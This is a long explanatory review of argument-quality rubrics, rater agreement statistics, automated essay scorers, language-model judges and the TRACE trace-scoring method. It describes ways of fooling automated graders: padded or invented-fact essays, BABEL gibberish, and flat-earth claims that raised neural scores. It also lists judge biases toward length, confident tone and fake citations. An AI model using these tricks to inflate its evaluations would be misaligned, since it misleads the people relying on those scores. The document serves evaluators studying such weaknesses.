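| Zohar and Nemet | Several reasons that use relevant, specific and accurate science | Lowers the rating if it is in a reason, but not if it is in the claim |
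| Sandoval and Millwood | Causal claims that fit a scientific theory and rest on enough data | Can lower the rating for conceptual quality |
| Clark and Sampson | Separate ratings for structure, support and science | Lowers the rating for science only |

Zohar and Nemet scored the facts in the reasons but not the conclusion, which made sense because they studied dilemmas in human genetics, where people can defend opposite conclusions. The same rule would work badly for Fran's question, which has a right answer.

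Clark and Sampson (2008), in *Assessing dialogic argumentation in online environments*, used their own framework to study how the structure of students' discussions relates to conceptual quality, meaning how good the science is. Applied to Fran and Amy, the framework rates support and science separately, which the five levels don't do. Fran's last reply gets a higher support rating than Amy's explanation because it reports evidence, but it gets the lowest possible science rating, while Amy's explanation gets the highest.

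Clark and Sampson found that coders agreed about the science in student arguments roughly as often as they agreed about the structure. They report agreement of 93 per cent on structure, 94 per cent on conceptual quality and 95 per cent on support in *Argumentative Knowledge Construction in CSCL*, a set of studies by Weinberger, Clark and colleagues on learning through online discussion. Their coders had flowcharts of yes-or-no decisions and a list of the right and wrong ideas students tend to have about the topic, so rating the science was mostly a matter of matching arguments to the list. However, somebody has to write a new list for every topic, and errors in the list make the agreement less valuable.

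Two experiments in the same collection suggest that argument structure and knowledge of the subject can improve separately. Groups of three education students discussed problem cases online, and some groups used a form that prompted them for the parts of an argument. In the first experiment, with 60 students, the form improved the structure of students' arguments and helped them learn more about how to argue. In the second, with 54 students, what they learned about the subject depended on whether their arguments applied the relevant theory to the case. Similarly, Sandoval had noticed in 2003 that students who could explain something in terms of the right theory often misread the data they used to support their explanation.

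Structure and correctness are related, since a student who understands a topic usually has more to say in support of a claim. *Analysis of factors that affect the nature and quality of student laboratory argumentation* reviews studies of chemistry laboratories, which found that argument quality correlated with academic performance. But those studies included holistic marks, and raters giving such marks may be responding to a right answer as well as to good structure. The classroom evidence probably supports treating structure as a rough sign of understanding among students who argue in good faith, but not as proof in any individual case.

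### Is critical thinking one skill or many?

Whether a single rubric can serve every subject depends partly on whether critical-thinking abilities carry over between subjects, which philosophers and psychologists have long disputed. Robert Ennis, an American philosopher of education, defined critical thinking as "reasonable reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do". This definition isn't limited to any subject, and Ennis held that some abilities, such as judging whether a source is credible, do carry over.

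John McPeck argued in *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) that a general skill of thinking makes no sense, because thinking is always about something. What counts as a good reason in history may not be a reason in physics. McPeck is close to Toulmin on this point.

Paul replied in *McPeck's Mistakes* (1985) that most of the problems people need to think about do not belong to one subject. Whether to build bike lanes is partly a question of traffic engineering, partly of economics and partly of what a city owes to people who can't drive. No single field has the standards to settle it, so someone has to weigh the fields against each other, and Paul thought this required standards that belong to none of them.

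The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham took McPeck's side in *Critical Thinking* (2007), an article for teachers, but he argued from how the mind works. Students can learn the advice to look at an issue from several perspectives, and may even remember to follow it, but if they know little about the issue, they will have no other perspectives to offer. They also find it hard to recognise that a problem in one subject has the same underlying form as one they have already solved in another.

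If Ennis and Paul are right, a general rubric measures a real skill, and a marker trained on essays about zoos can use it on essays about taxes. But if McPeck and Willingham are right, a high mark on one topic is weak evidence of how well a student will argue about another, and only someone who knows the subject can mark the parts that matter.

The two sides differ less on scoring than on theory. Ennis and Eric Weir wrote an essay test of general critical thinking in which students assess, paragraph by paragraph, a letter to a newspaper that argues for a ban on overnight street parking. Students need no specialist knowledge, but the scoring guide lists the fault to look for in each paragraph, so even this general test has a key specific to the question. McPeck's objection applies most strongly to accuracy and logic on the ten-criterion sheet, and hardly at all to the presence criteria.

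### Software that gave high marks to nonsense

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, began work on the first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, in the 1960s. It measured features that tend to accompany high marks from human readers, such as length, without interpreting the essay's meaning. Page called these features "proxes" because they approximated the qualities that readers care about. By 1999 Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, was using a more elaborate program, e-rater, alongside human readers to score essays on the admission test for business schools.

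Essay-scoring programs often agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. But this agreement was measured on ordinary essays by people who were trying to write well. Students who write long essays with varied vocabulary usually also have something to say, so a program can predict their marks without evaluating what the essays mean. The predictions fail when an essay is long and uses varied vocabulary but makes no sense.

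ETS itself looked for this weakness. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to write essays that would trick the program. One contributor wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them dozens of times and received the top mark.

Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the problem famous. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported on essays he had written to test e-rater. One blamed the rising cost of college on greedy teaching assistants, claiming that they earned six times as much as college presidents and received benefits such as private jets. It scored 6 out of 6. Perelman also found that a 716-word essay padded with nonsensical sentences scored 6, while a well-argued essay of 567 words scored 5.

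Paul Deane, a research scientist at ETS, replied that e-rater "is not designed to be a fact checker". ETS also argued that a student who could absorb Perelman's complicated advice for beating the program would be showing the kind of thinking the test was meant to reward. The first reply is a reasonable description of the software, but it means that a top mark did not indicate whether the essay was true. The second is less convincing, because making up a salary for teaching assistants takes no great skill.

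In 2014 Perelman and a group of students from MIT and Harvard built a program to generate essays that could fool scoring software. The Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, takes up to three keywords and returns a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. For a reporter from the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Perelman entered the word "privacy". The resulting essay, which included the sentence "Humankind will always subjugate privateness", scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a commercial essay-scoring product.

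*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes an ETS classifier that could tell BABEL's output from genuine essays. The following year, *Motherboard* reporters submitted BABEL essays to ETS's online practice service for the GRE, the admission test for graduate schools, and still got 4 out of 6. A human reader also marks essays on the real test, so a candidate could not have relied on BABEL to get that score.

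Newer scoring programs, built on neural networks, had a related fault. *My Teacher Thinks the World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) found that adding false statements to essays, including the claim that the world is flat, could raise their scores. Language models, which now mark student essays too, would probably recognise BABEL's output as nonsense. The essay about teaching assistants is a more serious test because it is grammatical, on topic and easy to follow, and it offers grounds for its claim. A gibberish detector would not flag it. To judge the claim, a scorer would have to look up what teaching assistants earn.

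### What the rubrics did well in class

A teacher who marks an argument about zoos or heat usually knows the subject and can ask the pupil what a sentence meant, so a structural rubric can be useful even if it doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

Scoring the parts of an argument can help diagnose where a class is weak. When Erduran and colleagues plotted how often each combination of parts appeared in a lesson, each teacher had a distinct profile that stayed much the same from one year to the next, even with different pupils. A trainer could use these profiles to see that one teacher's classes rarely offered backing and another's rarely produced a rebuttal. An evaluator with a thousand scored answers from a language model may likewise learn more from the rubric row that is usually low than from the average score.

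Dividing an argument into parts also gives teachers something specific to ask for. Teachers in the London project learned to respond to a bare claim with "How do you know?" and wrote worksheets with sentence openings for ideas and reasons. A pupil can act on the comment "add a reason" more easily than on a mark of 2 out of 4.

A shared vocabulary helps too, although six terms may be too many. Digital Promise's *MC2 Argumentation Research Primer* (2025) lists a simpler scheme of claim, evidence and reasoning among the most common in schools, but notes that critics find it too simple. The scheme has no place for rebuttals, and "reasoning" covers both warrant and backing, though coders had trouble telling those two apart anyway. NSTA's *Assessments and Student Samples*, a guide from an American association of science teachers, separately scores content knowledge, skill in building a scientific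 argument, and written communication. Fran could then get credit for citing an experiment and still find out that the conclusion was wrong.

Adopting a framework doesn't achieve any of this by itself. Osborne, Simon and Christodoulou later studied schools that taught argumentation with minimal outside support, and found few significant differences between their students and a comparison group in conceptual understanding, reasoning or attitudes to science.

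Paul and Elder's framework has less research behind it. In a 1998 doctoral study, Jennifer Reed compared sections of a community-college history course that used Paul's model with sections that did not. Students taught with the model did better at analysing historical documents and on Ennis and Weir's general essay test, but they did not know more history by the end. The result gives some support to the idea of a general skill. It also shows that marks for reasoning can change independently of factual knowledge.

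Evidence on how consistently raters apply Paul-Elder rubrics is even scarcer. The high agreement that Clark and Sampson reported is a poor guide, because their trained coders worked from flowcharts and a list of ideas about one topic, whereas a rater judging "depth" or "fairness" may have only a sentence of description. Putting several standards into one row, as UT Permian Basin's rubric does, probably makes agreement harder. A department that relies on such a rubric can check consistency fairly easily by having two raters mark the same few dozen essays independently and then compare their marks row by row.

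## Choosing who or what applies the rubric

To apply a rubric, evaluators usually choose trained raters without subject expertise, subject experts or language-model judges. They can also train a small program for one part of the job, such as the sentence classifier in Kim and Yang's TRACE. These options differ in cost, consistency and ability to detect false premises.

### Cost, consistency and false premises

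People need training before their marks agree. For *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, a 2025 preprint that appeared at an educational data mining conference in June 2026, Peczuh, Ashok Kumar and colleagues had four graduate students rate American school essays on six skills. The raters first spent three and a half hours each in meetings, or 14 person-hours in total, and practised on two sets of ten essays. Scoring 500 essays with OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $40, or 8 cents an essay.

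Experts cost more per hour, and there are fewer of them. Learning Commons (2026), which publishes software for rating student work, argues that having experts rate every student on every skill does not scale. It adds that experts sometimes disagree, and that some skills remain hard to rate consistently even after experts train together.

Suppose a bike-lane argument states that injuries fell by 40 per cent on the trial streets, when they fell by 4 per cent. A trained rater without the city's figures could not detect the error. A traffic engineer may find 40 per cent suspiciously large and check it. A language model relying only on its training would catch a well-known error more easily than a wrong injury figure for one city.

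Scorers of any kind do better when they have the source. The graduate students did not have the texts that some of the essays drew on, and the only skill on which they missed their target for agreement was the use of facts over opinions. When they discussed their disagreements, they found that most came from not having those texts.

| | Trained raters | Subject experts | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
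| Cost | Hours of training, then minutes per text | Higher pay, and few people available | Cents per text |
| Consistency | Moderate to high after training | Needs training too | Often near-perfect when the same judge repeats the task |
| Noticing a false premise | Only if they happen to know the facts or have the source | Best, within their own field | Fair for well-known facts, poor for local or recent ones without a source |

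### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of texts to which two raters give the same mark. This share can be misleading, because two raters who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this. Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
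| Rater A passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater A fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so raw agreement is 0.80. Each rater passes 70 per cent of the answers. If they had handed out those passes at random, both would have passed an answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time and both would have failed it 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

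> kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
> = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters here had a kappa of about 0.5, which sounds much less impressive than 80 per cent.

Kappa also depends on how common each mark is. If the raters both pass 85 answers, both fail 5 and split on 10 (5 each way), raw agreement rises to 0.90. But because each rater now passes 90 per cent of the answers, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. An evaluator should therefore report both raw agreement and kappa, along with how often each mark occurred.

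When there are more than two possible marks, a *weighted* kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. Under the common quadratic weights, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, also works for three or more raters. Researchers often ask for an alpha of at least 0.8, but Peczuh and colleagues accepted 0.6 because their work was exploratory.

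### Agreeing and being wrong

None of these statistics depends on whether the ratings are correct. Suppose two raters pass the same 70 answers and fail the same 30, so kappa is 1. If 25 of the passing answers rest on invented injury figures that neither rater looked up, both raters are wrong about a quarter of the 100 answers, but kappa is still 1.

This can easily happen when the raters share a blind spot, as two people without the city's figures do. It can also happen with two language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence from more than 350 models that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. A second judge from another company is therefore a weaker check than it seems. The same paper cites work in which panels of smaller judges from different companies reduced bias. However, *CARE* (2026),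 a paper on combining judges' scores, warns that biases can compound when an evaluator pools many judges.

### Which skills a model scores well

Peczuh and colleagues' raters marked 500 essays, scoring each skill on a five-step scale. The researchers then tested three language models against those marks. The best was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model they had trained on some of the marked essays. It agreed with the human marks at an overall alpha of 0.61. GPT-5 reached 0.54 with marked examples in its instructions and 0.49 without them. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and current models may well do better.

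The overall figure conceals large differences between skills:

| Skill | Agreement among the first four raters (alpha) | Best model's agreement with people (alpha) | Best model's exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesising multiple sources | 1.00 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Using facts over opinions | 0.57 | 0.55 | 49% |
| Avoiding logical fallacies | 0.79 | 0.41 | 50% |
| Drawing conclusions | 0.75 | 0.38 | 61% |
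| Using counterarguments | 0.70 | 0.32 | 47% |
| Evaluating the strength of evidence | 0.68 | 0.23 | 77% |

The raters' figures come from only ten essays, so the perfect 1.00 means little. The model did best on synthesising sources, but 91 per cent of the essays cited one source or none. The mark for those essays depended only on the number of citations, which is close to a presence criterion.

The model did worst on evidence strength, even though it matched the human mark 77 per cent of the time. Raters had given 73 per cent of the essays the same middle mark, which meant that the student had linked evidence to a conclusion without weighing it, and the model defaulted to that mark. Exact matches alone would have made evidence strength look like one of the model's best skills.

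The trained model also made surprisingly little use of the rubric. When the researchers removed the descriptions of each level from its instructions, alpha fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. The model had apparently learned how these raters tended to mark. But on skills it had not seen in training, alpha was about 0.42 with the descriptions and near zero without them. A department that changes its rubric can't assume that a judge trained on the old one will adapt.

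Learning Commons released a critical-thinking evaluator on 3 September 2026, with a rubric adapted from the same family of skill descriptions. The evaluator rates argumentative essays from grades 8 to 10 on five of these skills, leaving out logical fallacies. Its judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, receives the essay, the assignment and up to five source passages. The judge can therefore check whether a student reported a source correctly, which Peczuh and colleagues' raters could not do, but it can't determine from the passages whether the source itself is right. The evaluator also returns quotations from the essay for a teacher to check.

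Learning Commons says the evaluator is an early version, validated only with that one model. Other configurations, including cheaper models, gave lower and less stable agreement. The overall rating is meant for studying groups of essays, not for grading a student, because it is the median of the five skill ratings. An essay with the top rating on three skills and the bottom rating on the other two still gets the top rating overall, even if one of the two is counterarguments.

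### Stable judges that disagree with people

Language models can give far more repeatable judgements than people do without matching people's judgements more closely. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave twelve open models 13,952 pairs of short arguments from an online debate site. For each pair, the models chose the better argument, or called a tie, on each of three qualities. *Logical* quality is roughly cogency, *rhetorical* quality is how well the argument would persuade its audience, and *dialectical* quality is how far it helps to resolve the disagreement. The researchers compared the models' answers with crowdworkers' answers.

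The best model was Llama-70B with a few worked examples in its instructions. It gave the same answer in all three runs for every pair, but it matched the crowdworkers only 53 per cent of the time. Always choosing the crowdworkers' most common answer would have matched them about 47 per cent of the time, and random guessing 36 per cent. The paper reports a kappa of 0.49 for Llama-70B, but this overstates how well the model did, because random guessing scores 0.29 on the same measure and would score near 0 under the usual formula.

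The crowdworkers' answers are also an imperfect standard. Only one person judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

Llama-70B's agreement with people was almost identical on all three qualities, between 52.8 and 53.0 per cent, which is more troubling for anyone who wants a separate mark for logic. This would be expected if the model, the crowdworkers or both were forming one general impression and reporting it three times, although it does not prove that they were. Ocampo and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model bases its logic rating on confident phrasing.

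The models also agreed with each other more than with people. The researchers turned each set of comparisons into a ranking of the arguments. Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B come from different companies, but their rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with each other and only about 0.47 each with the human ranking. An evaluator who used one of these models to check the other would have been falsely reassured by their agreement.

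Language models seem to be worse at judging the quality of arguments than at other tasks involving arguments. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks, such as finding premises, identifying which side an argument takes and rating its quality. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 0.66 out of 1 on tasks about an argument's perspective and 0.48 on tasks about its quality. Larger models were noticeably better than smaller ones at finding the parts of an argument, but only slightly better on quality. This suggests that how well a judge labels a warrant is a poor guide to how well it can tell whether the warrant is good.

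### Building Toulmin's parts into the judge

Some evaluators add structure by dividing the judging among several copies of a language model. Park and Seo (2025) assigned Toulmin's parts to separate copies to assess students' critical thinking. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026), Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues built a similar scorer for student essays. Four copies of one model take the roles of claim, grounds, warrant and rebuttal, and argue about which mark from 1 to 6 an essay deserves, so Toulmin's parts organise the scorers' argument rather than the student's. A fifth copy reads the debate and decides the mark.

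The researchers tested the system on 72 essays, with twelve at each of the six marks. At first it gave the same mark as the expert raters on 20 essays, or 28 per cent. Giving every essay the same mark would have matched 17 per cent. Comments in the successful debates were more often tied to the rubric, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to require this. Exact matches rose to 29 essays, or 40 per cent. With the new instructions, the system corrected 17 marks but got 8 wrong that it had previously got right.

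The evidence for an improvement is modest. The researchers found the problem and tested the remedy on the same 72 essays, and the gain was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.036). They also made no comparison with a single judge, so the study does not show that splitting the work among Toulmin's parts helps.

After the revision, the number of debate turns that used the rubric to justify a point rose from 52 to 225. Before it, debates that reached the right mark had a clearly different pattern of argument from those that did not, but afterwards the patterns were practically identical. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may simply have made every debate sound grounded in the rubric, whether or not its mark was right. A teacher who read the debates to decide which marks to trust would have learned more from the earlier system, even though it was less accurate.

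A single prompt is simpler. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used one to grade advice that language models gave to people facing a conflict of values. In one scenario, someone planning a coastal town's summer festival must decide whether to allow a water-sports show. It would draw a crowd, but the local marine centre says boats and lights would harm a seagrass restoration next to the bay. The model recommends cancelling the show.

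The prompt told the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to treat the recommendation as the claim and the reasons as its support, and to give a mark from 1 ("very poor logic") to 5 ("excellent logic"). The judge had to check that:

- the reasons support the recommendation;
- they use facts from the scenario and do not invent any;
- the answer deals with the main trade-off or constraint;
- the recommendation is feasible, given what the person said;
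- nothing in the answer contradicts anything else.

The researchers link the trade-off to Toulmin's rebuttal and the constraints to his qualifier. The fit is loose, since an answer can discuss the trade-off without saying when its advice would be wrong. Before choosing a mark, the judge also had to check whether it would give the same mark if the reasoning supported a different stance. It then listed any unsupported claims and contradictions along with the mark.

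The prompt checks facts only against the scenario. If the marine centre were wrong about the boats, an answer that relied on its warning could still get a 5. This check is reasonable for invented scenarios, where there is nothing else to check against. It would be risky for medical or legal advice, because a user's mistaken belief would count as fact.

To validate the judge, 52 people rated 299 of the responses using the same instructions. Weighted kappa was 0.21 between the judge and a person and 0.10 between two people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take this as support for the judge, which also ranked the three methods being compared in the same order as people did. But both kappas are low, and a consistent judge can agree with each of two inconsistent raters more than they agree with each other. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people found the task hard than that the judge was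 accurate.

The researchers suspect that the judge also penalised some advice for its values rather than for weaker reasoning, although its instructions told it not to. Advice tailored to people who care most about things like status or independence averaged 3.68, compared with 3.86 for advice tailored to people who care most about others or about security.

### Length, confidence and citations

Judges have other preferences that affect marks for reasoning. The best known is for longer answers, but not every judge has it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer had been lengthened only with padding. Three of them, including a Llama model, favoured the padded answer, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When one answer had instead been cut short, every judge usually, and rightly, preferred the complete one. An evaluator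 has to test the particular judge, since correcting for a preference it does not have would introduce a new error.

Confidence also earns marks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for an authoritative tone, even when the content is wrong, among the documented biases of language-model judges. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people often share this preference. The row for qualifiers on the ten-criterion sheet is only a partial check on it, because the row gives marks for stating how strongly a claim holds, and "this is certainly true in every city" would satisfy that.

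*CARE* describes earlier work in which judges also gave too much credit to answers with citations, figures or a confident tone, even when these were irrelevant to the answer. Peczuh and colleagues found that their model gave too much weight to the number of citations in an essay on exploring Venus and missed contradictions in the conclusion.

Some preferences concern who wrote the answer or how the prompt is laid out. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which judges favoured models from their own family even on objective criteria, passing wrong answers at rates of up to 50 per cent. They also report that the order of the criteria and the labels on the marks can shift scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) examines whether it also matters if the best mark is the highest number or the lowest.

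Asking for separate marks helps with some of this. *CARE* reports that judges rely less on surface features when a rubric is split into parts such as accuracy, conciseness and style. That makes sense for length and tone, since a judge with a row for style can reward polish there. But the effect is probably limited. Ocampo and colleagues' models had separate questions for logic and rhetoric and did about equally well on both, and values seem to have affected the mark that Poole and Jahanbakhsh's judge was supposed to give for logic alone.

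Giving each criterion a separate mark can make the preference for citations worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives the example of a criterion for providing citations, which a system can satisfy with fake ones. A judge giving one overall mark might be suspicious of the fakes, but a judge asked only whether the text cites a source will correctly answer yes.

### Dividing the rows between scorers

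Different scorers can mark different rows of the rubric. A language-model judge can mark Toulmin's six parts and clarity at little cost, preferably with a separate request for each row. Huynh and colleagues found that a judge's ratings were closer to people's with separate requests than with one long list of questions.

The benchmark for the judge is the kappa between two trained people on each row of the rubric, measured on a sample of perhaps a hundred answers. If the two people agree on claims but not on warrants, the description of a warrant probably needs rewriting, and a better judge would not solve the problem.

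Someone who knows the subject, or a judge that has the sources, should score logic and accuracy. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends letting a judge answer "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, which reduces invented verdicts. On the ten-criterion sheet, an "unknown" for accuracy would be a blank that an expert could fill in later. An expert with time to check only one answer in ten should probably start with those that scored highest on the other criteria, because readers are most likely to believe them.

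## TRACE: an automatic score based on Toulmin's parts

Language-model judges usually return a score without showing which sentences determined it. Kim and Yang's TRACE, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the judge with a small sentence classifier and fixed arithmetic. The classifier labels each sentence of a reasoning trace with Toulmin's parts, and the arithmetic turns the labels into a score from 0 to 1. Anyone with the labels can recompute the score by hand and see what raised or lowered it.

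### Labelling the sentences

The program splits a trace into sentences, and the classifier gives each sentence zero or more of eight labels. Six are Toulmin's parts. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Monitoring covers self-checks, such as noticing an error, and evaluation covers judgements about whether the reasoning is correct. For example, "The answer is (B), which is correct" counts as both a claim and an evaluation, while "Hmm" gets no label.

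TRACE's labels are broader than Toulmin's terms. A rebuttal can be a counterargument, an exception or any alternative the model considers. A qualifier can express certainty as well as doubt. KISTI, the Korean research institute where Kim and Yang work, explains the classifier in a guide titled *TRACE-DeBERTa-v3-base*. The guide's sample output labels "Therefore, I conclude that the hypothesis is correct" as both a claim and a qualifier.

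Kim and Yang trained the classifier on about 100,000 sentences labelled by larger language models. They then compared its labels with those of three researchers on 400 sentences, using F1, a score that combines the share of the classifier's labels that were right with the share of the researchers' labels that it found. A perfect score is 1, and the classifier averaged 0.666 across the eight labels. It did best on qualifiers, at 0.821, because words such as "might" are easy to spot. It did worst on warrants, at 0.547, and missed nearly half of them. The coders in the London classroom studies also had trouble with warrants.

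The researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.672, and Kim and Yang conclude that the classifier is close to the best such an ambiguous task allows. They may be right, but the similar F1 and kappa values do not show this, because the two metrics measure different things.

### From labels to a score

The first part of the score, which Kim and Yang call State Validity, depends on whether each sentence has an approved set of labels. Despite its name, it does not test whether an argument is valid, so "state score" is a safer term. The approved sets are:

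- claim, grounds, warrant, backing or evaluation alone;
- claim with grounds, or claim with evaluation;
- warrant with grounds, or warrant with backing;
- backing with evaluation.

A sentence gets a mark of 1 if its labels match an approved set. Otherwise, its mark is the number of labels it shares with the closest approved set, divided by the number of different labels in the two sets together. For example, a sentence labelled claim and qualifier shares one label with the approved set "claim", out of two different labels, so it gets 0.5. A sentence labelled only qualifier, only rebuttal or only monitoring gets 0, as does a sentence with no label. The state score is the average of these marks.

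The second part, the transition score, depends on which labels follow each other. Good transitions include grounds or a warrant followed by a claim, monitoring followed by a claim, and a rebuttal followed by a claim or backing. Bad transitions are mostly signs of hesitation, such as one qualifier after another, monitoring next to a qualifier, or a rebuttal next to a qualifier. All other transitions are neutral. The program skips unlabelled sentences when it scores transitions. If neighbouring sentences have several labels, each label in the first forms a transition with each label in the second.

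> transition score = ½ × ((good − bad) ÷ all transitions + 1)
>
> TRACE = 0.7 × state score + 0.3 × transition score

A trace with only neutral transitions gets a transition score of 0.5. Kim and Yang give the state score more weight because they think the order of sentences matters little unless each sentence is well formed.

The bike-lane argument shows how this works on a very short text:

> Injuries fell on both trial streets. The city should add protected bike lanes.

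If the classifier labels these sentences as grounds and claim, each gets 1 and the only transition is good, so the text scores 1.00. Suppose the writer adds, "This would be a mistake on streets where the lanes block ambulances." The new sentence gets 0 because it is a rebuttal, which lowers the state score to 0.67. It also adds a neutral transition, which lowers the transition score to 0.75, and the total falls to 0.69. The same sentence would earn 3 more points on the ten-criterion sheet.

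Neither formula compares the sentences' topics, so "Injuries fell on both trial streets. Whales are mammals" would also score 1.00 if its sentences received the same two labels.

### A wrong chemistry answer that scores 0.86

Kim and Yang illustrate this weakness with a chemistry question that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, got wrong. The question asks whether oxygen is a weaker or stronger oxidant in basic solutions, and whether it reacts faster or slower in acidic ones. The right answer is "weaker" and "slower", but the model chose "weaker" and "faster".

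The model got the first half right by comparing two standard measurements of how readily oxygen gains electrons. For the second half, it reasoned that oxygen reacts faster in acid because acids contain more protons and protons speed up the reaction. Kim and Yang call this an overgeneralisation, because the reaction is often slower in acid.

The trace has 15 sentences, and 13 of them get full marks for their state, including seven that Kim and Yang mark as wrong. Of the other two, the one in which the model notes that it needs to think about reaction rates gets 0, and the one in which it decides to double-check its work gets 0.5. The state score is therefore 13.5 ÷ 15, or 0.90. Of the 27 transitions, 14 are good and none are bad, so the transition score is ½ × (14 ÷ 27 + 1), or 0.76.

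> 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.86

If the model had argued just as confidently that oxygen reacts more slowly in acid, the labels and the score could have been the same. The double-check did not help, because the model mainly rechecked the half it had got right and repeated its mistake about the other.

In a statement from KISTI (2026), Yang says TRACE can explain at which stage an AI system reasoned logically and at which "uncertainty or self-contradiction occurred". Here it located two harmless hesitations but gave full marks to every sentence that contained the error, so an engineer using the sentence marks to find the fault would have looked in the wrong place.

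Kim and Yang acknowledge this. They call a high score for a wrong answer a *false positive* and list several causes besides a false premise: misreading the question, making an arithmetic slip, relying on outdated knowledge, and choosing the wrong option after reasoning correctly. A reader who knew the subject could catch any of these errors, but none of them necessarily changes the labels.

### A correct diagnosis that scores 0.42

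The opposite case is a *false negative*, a right answer with a low score. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had to diagnose a 22-year-old man who had become withdrawn over the past six weeks and believed that aliens were sending him messages through the television. It correctly chose schizophreniform disorder. The table summarises the ten sentences the model wrote.

| What the model wrote | Labels | State mark |
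|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | None | 0 |
| The symptoms suggest psychosis, perhaps hallucinations | Monitoring, rebuttal | 0 |
| The messages could be a hallucination or a delusion | Claim, qualifier | 0.5 |
| Schizophreniform disorder requires one to six months of symptoms | Backing | 1 |
| Brief reactive psychosis follows an acute stressor, and there is none here | Rebuttal | 0 |
| So schizophreniform disorder is likely | Claim, qualifier | 0.5 |
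| Schizophrenia would need more than six months, and this is six weeks | Qualifier, rebuttal | 0 |
| So the answer is E, after a check of the duration rule | Claim, grounds, monitoring | 0.67 |
| "Yes." | None | 0 |
| So the answer is E | Claim | 1 |

The marks average 0.37. Of the 22 transitions, seven are good and six are bad, which gives a transition score of 0.52. Kim and Yang report the total, 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.52, as 0.42, which is less than half the score of the wrong chemistry answer.

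Kim and Yang think the model probably recalled the answer instead of deducing it, and that the low score is a useful warning that the process is fragile. This seems too harsh. The trace gives the rule for the disorder, compares it with the patient's six weeks of symptoms and rules out two similar conditions for good reasons, roughly as a clinician would. The two sentences that rule out the alternatives both get 0, although Kim and Yang mark them as correct. Deleting them would weaken the argument but raise the score to about 0.50 if the other labels stayed the same.

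### The reverse of classroom practice

Teachers treat qualifiers and rebuttals as signs of good reasoning. Erduran and colleagues reserve the top two of their classroom levels for arguments with clear rebuttals. A downes.ca summary of a study of 81 students at a university in Tianjin describes Toulmin's model as a way to help students with objections and the strength of their inferences, both of which they handle less well than other parts of an argument. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's automatic judge also treats its versions of the rebuttal and the qualifier as merits.

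TRACE lowers the score for both. Resolving an objection earns some credit, because a rebuttal followed by a claim counts as a good transition. But the rebuttal sentence still gets 0 for its state, and state has more than twice the weight of transitions. In the bike-lane example, adding a sentence labelled as a claim, "The city should still add them elsewhere", after the warning about ambulances would raise the total from 0.69 to 0.78. The two-sentence version without the objection would still score 1.00.

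A score could reasonably treat traces differently from essays. An essay's qualifier indicates how far to trust a finished claim, while "might" in the middle of a trace may only mean that the model hasn't reached an answer. If hedging words appear mainly before errors, penalising them could make the score more accurate. Experiments would need to test whether they do, and Kim and Yang's main evidence is a correlation between TRACE and accuracy.

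### A correlation between averages

Kim and Yang collected 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks, with up to 100 questions from each benchmark. For every combination of model and benchmark, they calculated the average TRACE score and the share of right answers. Across these 273 pairs, the correlation between the two was 0.741. Three simpler measures correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.147 for trace length, −0.207 for vocabulary variety and 0.221 for perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to a language model.

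A correlation between averages can be much stronger than the one between individual cases. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) describes an example from 1950, in which the sociologist William Robinson used US census data to compare race and illiteracy. The correlation was 0.946 across nine regions but only 0.203 across individuals. Inferring an individual correlation from a group one is called the ecological fallacy, and *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) notes that people who use grouped data still risk committing it. Because 0.741 is a correlation between averages, an evaluator judging a single answer still needs the correlation across individual answers.

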